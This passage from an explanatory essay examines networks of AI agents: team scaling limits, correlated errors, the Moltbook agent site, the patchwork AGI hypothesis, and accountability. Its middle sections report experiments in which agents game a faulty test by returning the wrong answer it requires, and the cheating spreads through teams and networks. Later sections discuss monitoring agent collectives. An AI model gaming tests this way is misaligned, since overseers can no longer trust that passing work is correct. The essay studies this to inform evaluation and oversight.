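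Teams also tended to do worse than single agents once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. This was the best-supported pattern in the study. It suggests that as individual models improve, teams will stop being worthwhile for many of today's tasks, though harder tasks that teams can help with may become feasible.

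The study used models from 2025 and teams of no more than nine agents. Each attempt had a budget of about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text), which is tiny for a job that would take a person a day. A fixed budget is a fair way to compare forms of organisation, but a rich company can pay for ten agents' full budgets instead of dividing one agent's budget among ten.

More money wouldn't stop coordination from growing, however. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns of reasoning that a team of n agents needs to the formula

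turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although both figures are extrapolated from smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point in application development. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the result. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such patterns to those in firms, which benefit from growth up to a point, after which further growth hurts them.

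A million agents therefore couldn't work as one team in which everyone keeps up with everyone else. They would have to form smaller groups that exchanged only their results. Large companies are organised this way, which also makes them easy to divide along departmental lines. A network could become more capable this way while becoming less like a single mind.

### Mistakes and bad habits

Several agents can catch one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. Suppose three agents each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and they go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

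3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028

If the three agents are copies that always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third agents add nothing. Real copies probably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. Using different models to reduce the overlap didn't help much in a small trial by Kim and colleagues. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated scored only 2 points higher.

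Agents can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used the same model. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as described. Agents that cheated passed the faulty test, for example by making their code return the wrong answer the test required.

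When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

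Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated in that later round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

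Contagion is a simpler explanation for the rising totals than the network having developed its own aim of passing its tests. Each agent has a task to finish, sees code that works and writes something similar, as people copy a neighbour who parks on the pavement without being fined. If the network had such an aim, we would expect agents to take different roles in achieving it, or to look for another way to cheat when the first one failed.

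The experiments weren't designed to detect aims like that, but two of the results are slight evidence against them. The networks worked on two programming problems, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second (Vaid counts an agent once for each round). A network that wanted to pass its tests would presumably have tried to cheat on both, although the second cheat may have been harder to copy. The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent did the next problem with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. The habit seems to have depended more on each agent's own conversation than on anything the group passed on.

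### A social network for machines

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote, launched in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active ones, which had produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The first paper describes a society with no human users, but the second mentions a continuing debate about human presence on the site. If people do take part, a post that looks spontaneous could be a person's idea.

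Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of the agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. This goes a little beyond the copying in Vaid's networks, because an agent that corrects another helps maintain a pattern in the group. But villagers also tell one another how to behave, and a village isn't an agent unless it can settle on views and act on them. Moltbook had many communities with their own norms, but no task that all its agents had to do together.

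Other studies make the site look even less like a mind. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that it may be "a thin simulacrum" of human social media, without sustained exchanges, though it allows that social behaviour among agents might take unfamiliar forms. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. But an upvote takes almost no thought, and a popular post isn't much of a broadcast unless other agents do something with it, so this concentration of attention may only look like a single stage for the whole site.

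### Would a network get there first?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a network of agents. By AGI they mean an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, no single agent can do all these tasks, but a group of agents with different skills can. They give the example of producing a financial report, with the work divided much as it was in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

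They give two main reasons. Individual models have uneven abilities, so they can make up for one another's weaknesses. Specialised agents are also cheaper, and a business won't pay for the most powerful model if a lesser one is good enough. General ability could then build up gradually as people connect more agents, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. It might even emerge without a coordinator, if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack.

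The first reason has already weakened. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues could say that most models couldn't handle software tasks that took longer than three hours, but single agents can now often do a day's work or more. The cost argument still holds, since a model that can do everything may be an expensive choice for simple tasks like sorting email.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and predicts that the coming leap in intelligence will be "plural, social", as it says earlier ones were. It points out that a single reasoning model already solves problems through something like a conversation between different points of view. This may show that good reasoning is social, but it is an awkward argument for networks, because a model that can hold the whole discussion by itself has less need for other agents.

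Schneider expects people to be part of the system as well. In her Global Brain Argument, AI systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others connect with search engines, apps and their users. People who send information to such a system and respond to what it sends back become parts of it. When she completed the paper in January 2025, she thought this was likely within five to ten years and might already have happened. Unlike Heylighen and his colleagues, she doesn't expect the whole internet to become one such system, and one of her examples is a global brain made up of services owned by Google's parent company. She doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious.

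On the opposing view, which Schneider calls the Standard View, a single system reaches AGI first and then improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5* gives a reason to favour single systems. A collective needs tasks that it can divide and has communication overhead, so a fast enough single system should be able to do anything a comparable collective can. A group may have more varied ideas, but one fast system could try the same approaches in turn. Kim and colleagues' results partly support this, because teams helped least where single agents were already good.

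The two routes may be hard to separate. A company that builds a very capable model can run thousands of copies of it, and those copies would be a collective even though they came from a single system. They would have the same training, the same owner and probably compatible instructions, and they could work in the same data centre, where communication is fastest. Most of the advantages that make a collective superintelligence plausible are therefore greater inside one company than among strangers' agents on the open internet. If a collective does become superintelligent first, it will more likely be one company's agents than the internet as a whole.

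### Whom to evaluate and hold responsible

If a single model reaches general intelligence first, it is fairly clear whom to watch. Its developer can test it before release and answer for what it does. If a patchwork of agents gets there first, every agent might pass its own tests and the combination could still be dangerous. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

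Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone. Other warning signs include a sudden jump in what a group can do and a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also want each agent to have a permanent identity, tied to a legal owner, before it can enter a market, and in some cases to put down a deposit that it loses if it does harm. They think such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see what agents send one another more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a model.

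Assigning blame is harder, because each of many agents may have contributed only a little to the harm. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity. But a loose network of agents with fifty different owners isn't a legal entity until somebody sets one up. A court would also need to know who belongs to the network before fining it, and Schneider says it may be hard to tell where such a network begins and ends, since one app can serve several networks.

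It can still look at who made the important decisions. In Vaid's experiments, an automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the faulty code. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labeled as accepted, and adding a single line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. If this happened in a real business, whoever ran the check would bear a lot of responsibility, whether or not they owned the agents.

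A company that runs thousands of copies of its own model is easier to hold responsible, but testing one copy isn't enough. Testing Vaid's main model on its own would have given little warning of how often it cheated in teams. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work during tests, and that systems accept code only after it passes tests the agents can't see.
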